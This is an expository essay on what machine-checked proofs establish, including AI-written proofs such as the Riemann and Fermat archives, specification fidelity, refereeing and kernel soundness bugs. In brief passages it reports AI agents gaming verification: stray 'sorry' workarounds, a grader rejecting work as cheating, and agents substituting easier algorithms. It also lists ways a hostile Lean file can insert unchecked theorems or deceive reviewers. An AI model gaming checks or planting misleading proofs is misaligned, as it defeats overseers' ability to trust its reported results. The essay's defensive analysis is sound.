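# How much confidence a formal proof should give when one cannot check or understand it

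## What a machine-checked proof establishes

A machine-checked proof is a logical argument written in a language so exact that a computer program can verify every step. Mathematicians use such proofs to settle theorems. Engineers use them to show that a program, chip or communication protocol behaves as its designers require, which they call formal verification. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of these proofs, and they at least understood what they had written. AI systems now produce proofs so long that nobody reads them. On 20 November 2026, L. Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof consists of 175,187 machine-written files and came with no paper. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, compiled the whole archive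 from source in just over 52 hours on a 20-core machine and gave the proof's status as "accepted by the Lean 4.33.1 kernel, not understood".

When readers cannot check or understand a proof, their confidence in the theorem should depend on what the computer has checked, which is narrower than the word "proof" suggests.

### Statements, axioms and the kernel

A *formal statement* is a claim in a logical language precise enough for a computer to process. An *axiom* is a statement assumed without proof. A formal proof derives a formal statement from axioms in steps that follow fixed rules. People or AI systems write such proofs in a *proof assistant*, software such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle that also checks them.

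Most of a proof assistant exists for convenience, including the editor, search procedures, and automation that fills in routine steps. A small part called the *kernel* decides whether a proof is valid. Lean's kernel is about 8,000 lines of code, according to *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), notes from a lecture at MIT. The other parts can be unreliable because the kernel rejects any invalid proof that faulty automation produces, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains about its own cryptographic project. For the same reason, the kernel's result does not depend on whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof.

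A very small theorem, adapted from the MIT notes, shows the division of labour:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

Everything before the sign `:=` is the statement: for any propositions p and q, given a proof `h` that both hold, "q and p" holds too. Everything after the sign is the proof, which takes the right half of `h`, a proof of q, and the left half, a proof of p, and joins them in that order. Lean treats a proposition as a type and a proof as an object of that type. The kernel works out the type of the proof and compares it with the type given in the statement. Here the two types agree, so the kernel accepts the proof. It makes the same comparison for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which depends on 1,478,219 theorems, definitions and other named items.

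To know what a proof establishes, a reader needs to understand only its statement and the definitions on which the statement relies. J. L. Nielsen objected that one of the Riemann archive's internal conditions, despite its geometric-sounding name, is just the constant `True`, and concluded that the theorem was empty. Schiller confirmed the observation but rejected the conclusion. A proof can contain pointless steps and still prove its theorem. The theorem would be empty if its statement included an impossible premise, because "if X then P" holds trivially for every P when X can never be true. But the archive's theorem has no premises, and its statement uses the definition in Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics, which the archive does not alter.

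### What the list of axioms reveals

Lean lets an author leave a hole in a proof with the word `sorry` and get on with something else:

```
theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := by sorry
```

This compiles, with a warning. Behind the scenes Lean fills the hole with an axiom called `sorryAx`, which, in the words of Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of its manual, "can be used to prove anything". An author can do the same damage with an axiom of their own:

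```
axiom anything_goes : False
theorem two_eq_five' : 2 = 5 := anything_goes.elim
```

`False` stands for a contradiction, from which every statement follows. A *proof of False* is a proof of a contradiction that the kernel accepts. The kernel worked correctly in this example, since 2 = 5 does follow from the axiom. A kernel has a *soundness bug* if it accepts a proof of something that does not follow from the axioms.

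The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, lists every axiom on which the theorem depends, including those it inherits from other theorems. Inherited axioms matter because, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns, the editor shows its double tick beside a theorem even when a lemma it relies on contains a `sorry`. `and_swap` depends on no axioms. Most serious mathematics in Lean depends on up to three: `propext` (equivalent propositions are equal), `Quot.sound` (one may treat equivalent objects as equal by passing to a quotient) and `Classical.choice` (one may pick an element from anything that is not empty). The list for the Riemann hypothesis contains exactly those three. Any other axiom needs an explanation, and a person has to judge it, because Lean cannot test whether a new axiom is consistent with the old ones.

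### A sorting function that returns nothing

For software, the formal statement is a *specification* of what a program or system is supposed to do. For example, someone who wants a function that sorts lists of numbers might specify that the output must be in order.

```
def Ordered (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (f xs)

def lazySort : List Nat → List Nat := fun _ => []

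theorem lazySort_ordered : Ordered lazySort :=
  fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

The specification requires that, for every input `xs`, no number in the output exceeds a later one. The function `lazySort` ignores its input and returns the empty list. An empty list has nothing out of order, so the kernel correctly accepts the theorem.

The missing condition is that the output must be a rearrangement of the input. *Specifications in Practice*, a chapter of course notes on Lean, defines a correct sort by the two conditions together and proves that insertion sort, which places each number in turn into an already sorted list, meets both. `lazySort` now fails on any list that has something in it. Neither condition would do alone, since a function that returns its input untouched satisfies the second. (The notes' own prose goes astray here and has the empty list passing the rearrangement test; the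 Lean definition beneath it is right.)

Even "rearrangement" has to be defined carefully. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) observes that for lists without repeats, it is enough to require that the same numbers occur in both lists. If a list has repeats, a function that turns 1, 1, 2 into 1, 2 would also meet that requirement, so a faithful definition has to count how many times each number occurs.

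With both conditions in place, the theorem is useful because it covers every list of natural numbers, while testing covers only the lists somebody tried. But it doesn't limit how much time or memory the sorting takes. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, from a widely used Rocq textbook, gives the same two-part specification and says that it will not prove anything about time or space. Insertion sort and merge sort both satisfy the specification, but on a million numbers in reverse order, insertion sort makes about 500 billion comparisons and merge sort makes at most about 20 million. Lean and Rocq require an ordinary function to give a result on every input, so the proof also comes with an assurance that the computation ends, but not that it ends within a practical time.

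AI agents have already found this gap. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write both the programs and the proofs in 43 software repositories. In five runs across three repositories, an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one of its own. The agents proved all 250 specifications in those runs, compared with 201 when they had to use the original algorithms. Ye and colleagues do not count this as cheating, which seems fair because the specifications did not require speed.

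The theorem also does not cover the program that actually runs. It concerns a function in Lean's logic, and a computer executes a translation of that function. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, lists what else a user of the compiled program must trust: any hand-written code that replaces Lean functions, the Lean compiler that produces C code, and the C compiler that produces machine code. The hardware and operating system must then execute the result faithfully. If the machine runs out of memory halfway, the program returns no list. If an engineer rewrites the function by hand in C, the numbers change too, because Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit and C's integers do.

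### From "accepted" to "true of the world"

Four things have to hold before the kernel's acceptance tells anyone that the claim they care about is true.

1. **The checker is sound.** If it accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, and the axioms do not contradict one another.
2. **The statement means what people take it to mean.** This property, *fidelity*, covers the definitions as well as the sentence itself. The first specification of sorting lacked it.
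3. **The model matches the system.** A *model* is the mathematical description to which the proof applies, as distinct from the thing it describes. For sorting, the model is the function in Lean's logic and the system is the compiled program on a particular computer.
4. **The report of the check is accurate.** Somebody really ran the checker, on these files, with this list of axioms, and the announcement matches the theorem.

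The third requirement does not apply to pure mathematics, since objects like the zeta function do not describe a physical device. The other three apply to both theorems and software. The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for acceptance to have its usual meaning. Some engineers use a similar phrase for the kernel alone, but for a running program the trusted base also includes the compiler. A *false acceptance* occurs when a claim is presented as formally proved and the intended claim is false. Presenting `lazySort` as a verified sorting function would be a false acceptance, even with no fault in any of the software.

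Machines can do most of the checking for soundness. An *independent checker* is a separately written program that re-checks a proof exported from the proof assistant, so the result need not depend on one program being free of soundness bugs. In November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench, was running 36 checkers and variants, written in languages from Rust to COBOL, against 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Lean's official kernel classified all 247 correctly, but several others accepted invalid proofs. Passing these tests does not guarantee that a kernel is sound, and kernels have had soundness bugs, including one that Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records as fixed in July. Tests also cannot establish that the underlying logic is consistent, which is a question for logicians.

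A machine can also repeat a reported check, provided it has the same files. Schiller knew of other groups that had run independent checkers on the Riemann archive, but could not establish that they had used an identical copy, because copies with the same number of files can still differ. The audit therefore gives a digital fingerprint of its input, so that anyone can check whether their own copy matches.

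Human judgement is hardest to replace in checking fidelity. Software can confirm that a theorem matches a reference text character for character, and it can run sanity checks, such as whether `lazySort` meets the specification, but someone has to think of `lazySort` first. *Vero* accepted formal proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy, which caught errors that manual review had missed, but Ye and colleagues concede that the method cannot show that a satisfiable specification is the right one. Freer and Subramanian call the danger of a wrong specification "specification risk", and mis-stated theorems do turn up in practice. Reading a statement can be slow even for an expert. *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) reports that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a person-week to understand the main theorem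 about seL4, a verified operating-system core, well enough to lecture on it.

Experiments can partly check whether a model matches the real system. Amazon runs 100 million tests a night comparing its authorisation software, Cedar, with a Lean model of it. Such tests can find a mismatch only in behaviour they exercise and record. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of row-hammer attacks, in which rapid access to one part of a memory chip flips bits in neighbouring parts. Proofs about programs normally assume that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. The attack breaks that assumption, so the computer is insecure even though the proof is still valid. Deciding which physical effects to include in the model requires knowledge of the machine and of the people who might attack it, and verified software has failed because its model left out effects that mattered.

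The proof is still useful. Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 verification, said its effect was to "take 7,500 lines of C code out of the equation", leaving a far shorter list of assumptions for people to examine.

### Honest proofs and proofs that may mislead

How closely to check each requirement depends on where the proof came from. The Lean Language Reference calls a proof attempt *honest* when its author is trying to produce a valid proof, though both the author and their automation can make mistakes. It calls an attempt *malicious* when the code is written to trick the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

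Freer and Subramanian point out that a language model may find workarounds that make the code compile, such as a stray `sorry`, without intending to deceive anyone. In *Vero*, the grader rejected the strongest agent's work as cheating on 14% of the specifications that the agent failed to prove.

If the author is honest, the tick in the editor and a clean list of axioms are enough for everyday purposes, because a mistake would get through only if it happened to hit a flaw in the checker. An adversary can search for such a flaw. Lean files can also run programs while they compile, so a hostile file might insert a theorem that the kernel never checked, change the meaning of the notation in the statement, or tamper with the computer doing the checking. *Type Checking in Lean 4* also describes ways to deceive the human reader, such as using characters that look alike or changing a definition in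 a place no referee will look.

For such cases the manual recommends a tool called comparator. The person who wants the proof writes the statement in their own file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, confirms that its statement and all the definitions behind it match that file exactly, and rejects any axiom not on the permitted list. It can also pass the exported proof to several independently written kernels. Anyone relying on the result must still trust Lean's logic, comparator and its sandbox, and the person who wrote the statement, and must assume that the kernels don't all share a bug.

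## Whether a proof one cannot follow is a reason to believe

Suppose a proof passes every check: several kernels accept it, its axioms are the usual three, and an expert has approved the formal statement. Some critics hold that a reader still has little reason to believe the theorem, because nobody has followed the argument. Computer scientists made this criticism of proofs about programs in the 1970s, long before AI mathematics, and a philosopher soon made a related point about a theorem on maps. Two of the original critics returned to it in November 2026, after OpenAI had released hundreds of machine-written manuscripts.

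### Belief as the work of a community

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, best known in its 1979 version, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis begin with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Hardly anyone writes out a formal derivation. A mathematician offers an informal argument, and colleagues read, referee, review and discuss it, and restate it in their own terms. They also generalise the theorem, use it, and connect it with other theorems. At each stage someone may notice a mistake. When Paul Cohen announced his results on the limits of the axioms of set theory in 1964, very few logicians believed his proofs. Others then recast his method, called forcing, in more familiar terms. By 1976 half the papers in a random selection from a leading logic journal depended on it.

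De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that colleagues would never read and reuse proofs about programs, because the theorems are long, shallow and specific to one piece of software. They did not expect automation to help either. They pictured a programmer who leaves a 300-line routine with an automatic prover and returns hours later to the word "VERIFIED" and a 20,000-line proof.

DeMillo and colleagues describe mathematical life convincingly, but their conclusion doesn't follow from that description. Mathematicians test a proof by reading, refereeing and restating it, but they test a theorem by using it and connecting it with others. They can use and connect a theorem whose proof nobody has read, and if it is false, one of them may eventually derive a contradiction from it. DeMillo and colleagues count the absence of such contradictions as evidence. They also concede that very few theorems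 pass through all seven stages. They cite Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that over 200,000 new theorems appeared every year, and add that mathematicians ignored most of them. If belief required the whole social process, mathematicians would have little reason to believe most of what is in their own journals.

One of the paper's stories shows that reading a proof can fail to reveal an error in it. An American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find the other's error, although each badly wanted to. The deadlock ended when a third group produced another proof, which supported the American result.

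### Surveyability and testimony

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a program that checked 1,936 configurations. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Proofs had always been *surveyable*, meaning that a person could take in the whole argument and check it, but nobody could survey this one. He argued that accepting the theorem means relying on evidence that a machine worked properly, much as a physicist relies on an instrument, so mathematics now depended partly on empirical evidence.

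The part of the proof that people could check was not obviously safer. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, recalls that about ten thousand cases also had to be checked by hand. Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of that work, and nobody seemed worried about errors there. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, adds that every modern mathematician already trusts tens of thousands of pages of other people's work. An extreme case is the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, about a hundred authors wrote the original proof across hundreds of articles, and no referee read all of it. Mathematicians announced it as complete in 1983, but one case remained open until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in more than 1,200 pages.

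Paulson also denies that computer proofs make mathematics empirical. He notes that extensive calculations had long suggested that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but nobody accepted them as a proof. He is right about how the evidence supports the theorem, because a proof covers every case, whoever or whatever checks it, while a calculation covers only the cases somebody tried. Tymoczko can also be right, because his point concerns the reader, whose reasons for thinking that a valid proof exists do include facts about computers. Those facts matter only insofar as the computer might have erred, and repeating the check on other machines can make that chance very small.

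Mathematicians eventually adjusted to large computer proofs. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe how authors came to publish code that others can run, confine the computation to clearly stated lemmas, and supply data for sanity checks. These habits made mathematics more like the natural sciences, as Tymoczko had said. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, so readers no longer had to trust a program written for that one theorem.

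The philosopher Tyler Burge questioned whether reliance on a machine is empirical. People know most of their mathematics because someone told them. In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), Burge defends the view that a person may accept what an apparently rational source presents as true, without first gathering evidence that the source is reliable, unless there is a stronger reason for doubt. Perception gives the person access to the claim, but it need not be part of the justification. So a person can learn a theorem from a computer, as from a colleague, and their knowledge of it need not be empirical.

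Burge's principle is a good answer to the charge that belief in an unread proof must be irrational. A chemist who uses a theorem from a textbook, for example, isn't irrational. But the principle sets only a default, and it doesn't specify how confident to be.

Default trust in a proof's author can lapse when experts disagree. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about sums of whole numbers, passed peer review and appeared in his own institute's journal in 2021. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix had already reported a gap that they believed no small change could repair, so an outsider cannot simply take either side's word. Trust can also lapse when a source may be trying to deceive. Lean's developers class unreviewed AI proofs as malicious and ask users to rely on the checker rather than trust the author by default.

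### Reading the checker instead of the proof

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, accepts more of the social view than Burge does. He assumes that belief requires some personal experience of understanding and agrees that theorems gain credibility through the scrutiny of a community. But he rejects the 1979 paper's claim that people must believe a machine-checked proof "blindly as a pure act of faith, or not at all".

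He imagines someone handing over computer files said to contain a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. No such proof existed in 1997, but in September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had completed one, in more than thirteen million lines. A simple program can decide whether the files hold a valid derivation, but no program can decide whether the derived formula is really Fermat's theorem, because that requires comparing the formula with an informal idea. The recipient therefore has to read the statement and its definitions. They can leave the proof itself unread if they understand the checker, which can be short enough to study because it does not have to search for proofs.

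Reading a proof checker instead of the proofs it has checked saves effort only if the checker is shorter. J Moore, one of the creators of an early system called NQTHM, commented that for a long time anyone who wanted to believe everything it had checked would have done better to read all the proofs, because the program was longer. Today the proofs are far longer than the checker. The Riemann archive has more than 17 million lines, about two thousand times as many as Lean's kernel.

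Pollack's proposal also leaves the social process a role. A community can study a few small checkers, referee them and try them on many proofs, and that work gives more reason to trust every later proof the checkers accept. DeMillo and colleagues had assumed that each unreadable proof would need its own scrutiny.

Pollack admits that his reduction is incomplete. The checker depends on a compiler, an operating system and a processor, and believing that a processor works means believing some physics. Someone could verify all these layers, but the verification would be another huge formal proof that needed its own trusted checker. In practice, he thinks it "incredible" that independent platforms would err in the same way. But changing platforms would not reveal a bug in the checking program itself, so he also recommends separately written checkers.

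Few people who cite a Lean theorem have read the kernel. The rest rely on the word of those who have, so for them Pollack's justification reduces to Burge's.

### How well people check proofs

The 1979 argument faults machine checking for not meeting the standard of human scrutiny. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist writing as an outsider to mathematics, collects testimony that this scrutiny can be weak. The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson wrote that many papers in refereed journals, and he thought most, are not really refereed. Editors of leading journals told the researcher Christian Greiffenhagen that they first ask for quick opinions on whether a result is important. The check for correctness comes later, takes a long time and does not guarantee that the result is correct.

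Even years of expert refereeing can fail to verify a proof fully. The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of referees, who worked for years and then said they were only "99% certain", because they could not check all the computations. The main paper appeared in 2005 with their caveat.

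That 99% was a considered opinion, but nobody could test it against a track record. Taken at face value, it leaves a 1% chance of error after one of the most thorough refereeing efforts in the history of the subject. Hales had meanwhile begun Flyspeck, a project to formalise the whole proof, which finished in August 2014. It covered the part the referees had been unable to check, though a flaw has since been found in the formal statement.

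Even the person who understands a proof best may be unsure of it. Scholze, who had already won a Fields Medal, worked out the central theorem of a new foundation for topology during one week in July 2019, almost entirely in his head. According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math*, he finished it on a Friday because he doubted that he could rebuild the argument in his mind after a weekend away. He was not certain the proof was right, because it had so many connected parts that he could easily have missed something. In December 2020 he asked the Lean community to check it, writing that it might be his most important theorem and adding, "Better be sure it's correct".

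About a dozen mathematicians joined the Liquid Tensor Experiment. They split the proof into lemmas and shared them out on a discussion board, where Scholze answered their questions. At the end of May 2021 Lean accepted the part that had worried him most, and the group completed the main theorem in July 2022. The machine check depended on people understanding each step well enough to formalise it, but it gave Scholze the confidence he had not gained from understanding alone.

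Vladimir Voevodsky, another Fields medallist, stopped trusting reading as a way to check proofs. Years after publishing one of his important papers, he found that a key lemma in it was wrong. He also made a false claim in a well-known paper that he wrote in 1989 and published in 1991. He blamed the fact that nobody checks a hard technical argument in detail when they trust its author. He spent his last years building foundations for machine-checked mathematics.

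Refereeing has had great successes too. In 1993 Nick Katz's questions exposed a gap in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it a year later. But an ordinary paper gets far less attention than Wiles's proof, which, as Fukui notes, was the most important result in decades and was being read by the best possible experts.

### How often published proofs are wrong

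Nobody has a good estimate of how often published proofs are wrong. Gwern collected the available evidence in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* and calls it anecdotal. The most quoted figure comes from Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, a journal that summarises new papers. Richard Hamming reported in 1998 that, in Boas's view, most of the new results were true but the proofs were "perhaps half the time plain wrong". This is one editor's impression, reported secondhand, and it doesn't distinguish a missing case from a hopeless argument. A mathematician whom Anders Sandberg asked put the share of papers with flaws this serious much lower, at about 1%. Neither figure comes from sampling papers and checking them. Counting published corrections would not help much either. Fukui cites a study by Grear, which found that mathematicians very rarely publish corrections, although mathematics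 is not notably freer of error than other fields.

The nearest thing to an audit is a story Gian-Carlo Rota told about David Hilbert's papers. When German publishers prepared Hilbert's collected papers, they found them full of errors and hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them. In three years, she corrected every paper without major changes to the theorems, except for a late one that claimed to prove the continuum hypothesis. The account is second-hand and covers only one, exceptional mathematician.

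For anyone deciding what to believe, it matters what kind of error these anecdotes describe:

- **The proof has a repairable fault.** The theorem survives, as most of Hilbert's did.
- **The proof fails and the theorem is true.** Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. A correct proof took until 1976.
- **The theorem is false.** Voevodsky's 1991 claim is one example. Another is Francesco Severi's presumption about the geometry of surfaces, which David Mumford refuted.

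If Boas was right, a random paper from his day had roughly an even chance of a wrong proof and a much smaller chance of a false theorem. Someone who wants to use the theorem should worry only about the second chance, which is harder to estimate because a false theorem will go unnoticed if nobody uses it.

Wrong proofs often have true conclusions, which Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, explains by the plan of the argument. Authors could correct some flawed proofs because the plan was robust, while other accepted proofs turned out to be fundamentally wrong. Klowden and Tao similarly argue that a misplaced sign can invalidate a long calculation, but that someone can probably fix the slip if the author has isolated the main difficulties and dealt with them by methods that worked in similar cases. Experienced readers sense this before they check any details, and Klowden and Tao call it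 a proof's "smell".

Fukui's own experience shows that such a judgement can be right without identifying the error. He submitted a paper claiming that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer declined to look for the error, explaining that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a hidden one, and suggested formalising the argument in Lean. Fukui did so with AI coding agents. One step required him to state a claim that his manuscript had passed over, and he saw that he had no proof of it. He had argued that certain polynomials are not perfect squares, but he needed to show that their *values* are never squares. For example, the polynomial t² + 1 is not a perfect square, but its value at t = 0 is 1, which is a square.

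Forecasts of this kind work less well on AI-written mathematics. Klowden and Tao observe that a human author with poor intuition usually leaves superficial signs of it, but a model can produce a polished text around an elementary mistake that no one can repair. They were describing the models of early 2026, and later ones are much stronger. Even so, the anecdotes show a reassuring pattern of wrong proofs of true theorems only for people, who chose what to prove by intuition and tested it on examples. Machines have no comparable record, so a formal check is more valuable for an AI manuscript than for a human one.

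### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, produced by an unreleased model, on 372 mathematical problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 8 October it had revised more than a dozen others, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026).

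Mathematicians could have read only a fraction of the manuscripts in a day, so three in 722 is not an error rate. The number of attempts also matters. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If, for illustration, the model wrote a convincing but wrong solution to 2% of the problems it did not solve, and OpenAI published all of these, about 74 of the 372 would be wrong, or a fifth. Even a model that rarely makes such mistakes could fill a large part of such a collection with them, unless something filters them out.

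Lean is such a filter because its kernel rejects a derivation that depends on a wrong sign. Signal Desk reports that OpenAI counted 300 formalised main results for 719 manuscripts, while the critics below give 162 papers. The counts may come from different dates, since OpenAI had promised to add formalisations as it obtained them. On either count, most of the manuscripts lacked this check.

DeMillo and Lipton, who wrote the 1979 paper with a third author, took the release as confirmation that they had been right. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they call it industrial pollution. They write that models have made arguments effortless to produce while human attention remains scarce, so a company that posts hundreds of manuscripts makes the world's mathematicians its unpaid moderators. This is a serious complaint about how OpenAI behaved, and it would stand even if every theorem were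 true. They also make three arguments about whether to believe a Lean-checked theorem.

One objection is that an AI system that writes its own definitions could produce a flawless proof of the wrong statement. This danger is real, and it is the problem of fidelity. Leonhard Euler's formula shows how hard definitions can be to get right. It says that the number of corners of a solid, minus its edges, plus its faces, is 2, but the answer is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a cavity inside. Mathematicians needed a century of counterexamples to define the solids for which the formula holds. However, this happened in informal mathematics, where nobody had to write the definition down. Paulson, discussing the same example, observes that errors are more common in proofs than in definitions. DeMillo and Lipton take the objection further, predicting that for truly interesting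 theorems the definitions will never settle and formal provers "will always report *FAILED*". The four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem already contradict this prediction.

They next ask who checks the checker. A reader must trust Lean's kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system underneath. During 2026, people and AI agents found soundness bugs that let false proofs through, which matters to how much confidence a kernel deserves. But their list of things to trust should not include the private reasoning of the language model that wrote the proof, because the kernel checks the proof regardless of that reasoning. The regress also applies to people who read proofs, since they rely on their own memory and attention. As Pollack says, everyone who reads mathematics has believed a proof and later seen an error in it. If the lack of a final checker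 ruled out believing a proof, it would rule out believing refereed theorems too.

A better version of this argument is that while a mistake in a journal article damages the work that depends on it, a soundness bug in a kernel could in principle allow a proof of anything in every project that uses that kernel. DeMillo and Lipton call this a "Single Point of Collapse". Independent checkers reduce the danger if they do not share the bug.

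In their last argument, they grant that the statement is right, the checker is perfect and the proof has no errors, and then ask, "So what?" They consider the proof effectively useless if a graduate student can't learn a new idea from it. They compare a verified proof to a single bit of information, 1 for verified and 0 for not. The comparison is apt, but it counts against such a proof less than they suppose, because whether a theorem is true is a yes-or-no question, and one bit is all the information its answer can contain.

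### Whether it is true and why it is true

By that point DeMillo and Lipton have changed the subject from whether the theorem is true, which they grant, to whether anyone understands why. Their slogan, "correctness is not comprehension", separates the two questions, but they then treat the lack of comprehension as a reason to deny that a Lean-checked argument is a proof at all. They also challenge AI companies to send someone to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to explain one result and answer questions from the floor. This is a good test of whether anyone understands the result, but not of whether it is true, since a speaker could fail with a true theorem or, like Kempe, persuade an audience with a broken proof. Near the end they allow that machine checks and human examination "offer different grounds for rational inference", which is a much weaker but more defensible position.

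In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston, a geometer and Fields medallist, separated the question of whether a theorem is true from the question of why it is true. He held that mathematicians' real product is human understanding. He thought the controversy over the four-colour proof had little to do with doubts about the theorem. People wanted to know why it was true, and they could not learn that from a computer's list of cases.

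Klowden and Tao say a good explanation identifies which part of the argument contributes most to the result, which part is new, and which parts are routine. This lets a mathematician judge whether the method will work elsewhere. A formal proof includes none of this information, and a model trained only for correctness may write what they call "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but give very little insight. Fukui calls the resulting gap an "understanding debt" and argues that people must close it to use the method again, but not to know that the theorem is true.

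Understanding a proof can help people judge whether a result is true, because it helps them notice mistakes in the statement. Klowden and Tao give the example of an AI system that takes Fermat's Last Theorem to allow zero. The theorem is then false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and the system can produce a formally verified disproof. Anyone who looks at this counterexample can see that something is wrong with the question, but the same mistake might go unnoticed in a disproof of thirteen million lines. People who know why a theorem holds also know roughly what should happen when a condition changes, and they notice when a proof comes too easily. People who rely on a proof they have not read lose that warning, so they have to examine the statement more closely.

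Mathematicians can use a theorem before they have an explanation for it. A projective plane of order 10 would be a pattern of 111 points and 111 lines, in which any two points share exactly one line and any two lines cross at exactly one point. In 1989 a computer search, which took thousands of hours on supercomputers, found that none exists. Clement Lam, who led the search, called the result only "nearly certain" and recommended independent checking. More recently, others confirmed it with a SAT solver, a program that settles large logical problems and can output a proof of its answer. The proof is so large that no one can survey it, but according to Paulson the result still has major implications for combinatorics.

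## Errors in the proof checker

DeMillo and Lipton are right in principle that a proof checker can be a single point of collapse, because one mistake in its kernel can let it accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. In 2026 people used AI models to look for such mistakes and found them in Rocq, in Lean, and in the independent checkers that Lean users run to check proofs a second time. How much this should worry someone who relies on a machine-checked theorem depends on where the mistakes were and how a proof could end up relying on one.

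### Small kernels and large consequences

The small-kernel design goes back to N. G. de Bruijn, whose Automath system dates from the late 1960s. The kernel protects users from most faults elsewhere in the system, but every theorem depends on the same few thousand lines of code.

A fault in those lines is worse than a fault in ordinary software because a contradiction can be used to prove anything. If a spreadsheet miscalculates dates in leap years, its other sums are still right. But suppose a kernel accepts a proof that 0 = 1. Then it also accepts that "0 = 1 or the Riemann hypothesis is true", since the first half has been proved. The kernel still accepts the ordinary proof that 0 ≠ 1, which rules out the first half, so the Riemann hypothesis follows. The same argument proves that the hypothesis is false, or proves any other claim. A mistake in how the kernel handles an obscure data type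 that no number theorist would use can therefore make every statement in number theory provable.

A soundness bug affects only proofs that use it. If every step of a proof is valid, the proof remains valid after someone finds a bug, and running the repaired kernel on it will confirm this. The danger grows when people build on one another's files. A post on the security site Openwall (2026) compares a false theorem in a shared Lean package to a compromise of the software supply chain, since projects that import the package may inherit the error.

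### Mistakes in the logic, the kernel and the software around it

If the rules of a logic are inconsistent, even a flawless kernel will accept a proof of a contradiction. In 1971 Per Martin-Löf proposed a type theory, a logic in the same family as Lean's, in which the collection of all types was itself a type. Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction from it.

*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) explains how logicians have tied the risk of such a flaw in Lean to the risk of one in set theory. Most mathematicians regard the ZFC axioms of set theory as the foundation of their subject. Lean's logic is somewhat stronger and corresponds to ZFC plus infinitely many *strongly inaccessible cardinals*, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations on sets. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro each proved one half of this correspondence,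 and together their results show that a contradiction in either system would produce one in the other. Set theorists have studied these cardinals for most of a century without finding a contradiction.

A consistent theory can still prove false statements. For example, if ZFC is consistent, it remains consistent after someone adds the false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". Bresolin and Mamino note that Lean can even construct a model of this extended theory. Their own theorem gives a closer match between Lean and ZFC with the extra cardinals, showing that the two prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

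Consistency alone would ensure that Lean's logic cannot prove the Riemann hypothesis if the hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that every whole number has a certain property, which can be checked by calculation for any given number. If the hypothesis were false, some number would lack the property. Lean's logic could prove this by calculation, and a proof of the hypothesis would then contradict it.

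A kernel can also implement sound rules incorrectly. Lean's kernel contains more than the bare rules, because checking a large library with those alone would take far too long. It stores the results of comparisons it has already made, and it passes arithmetic on large numbers to an ordinary arithmetic library. It also generates the reasoning principles for each new data type a user defines. Several of the faults found in 2026 were in these parts.

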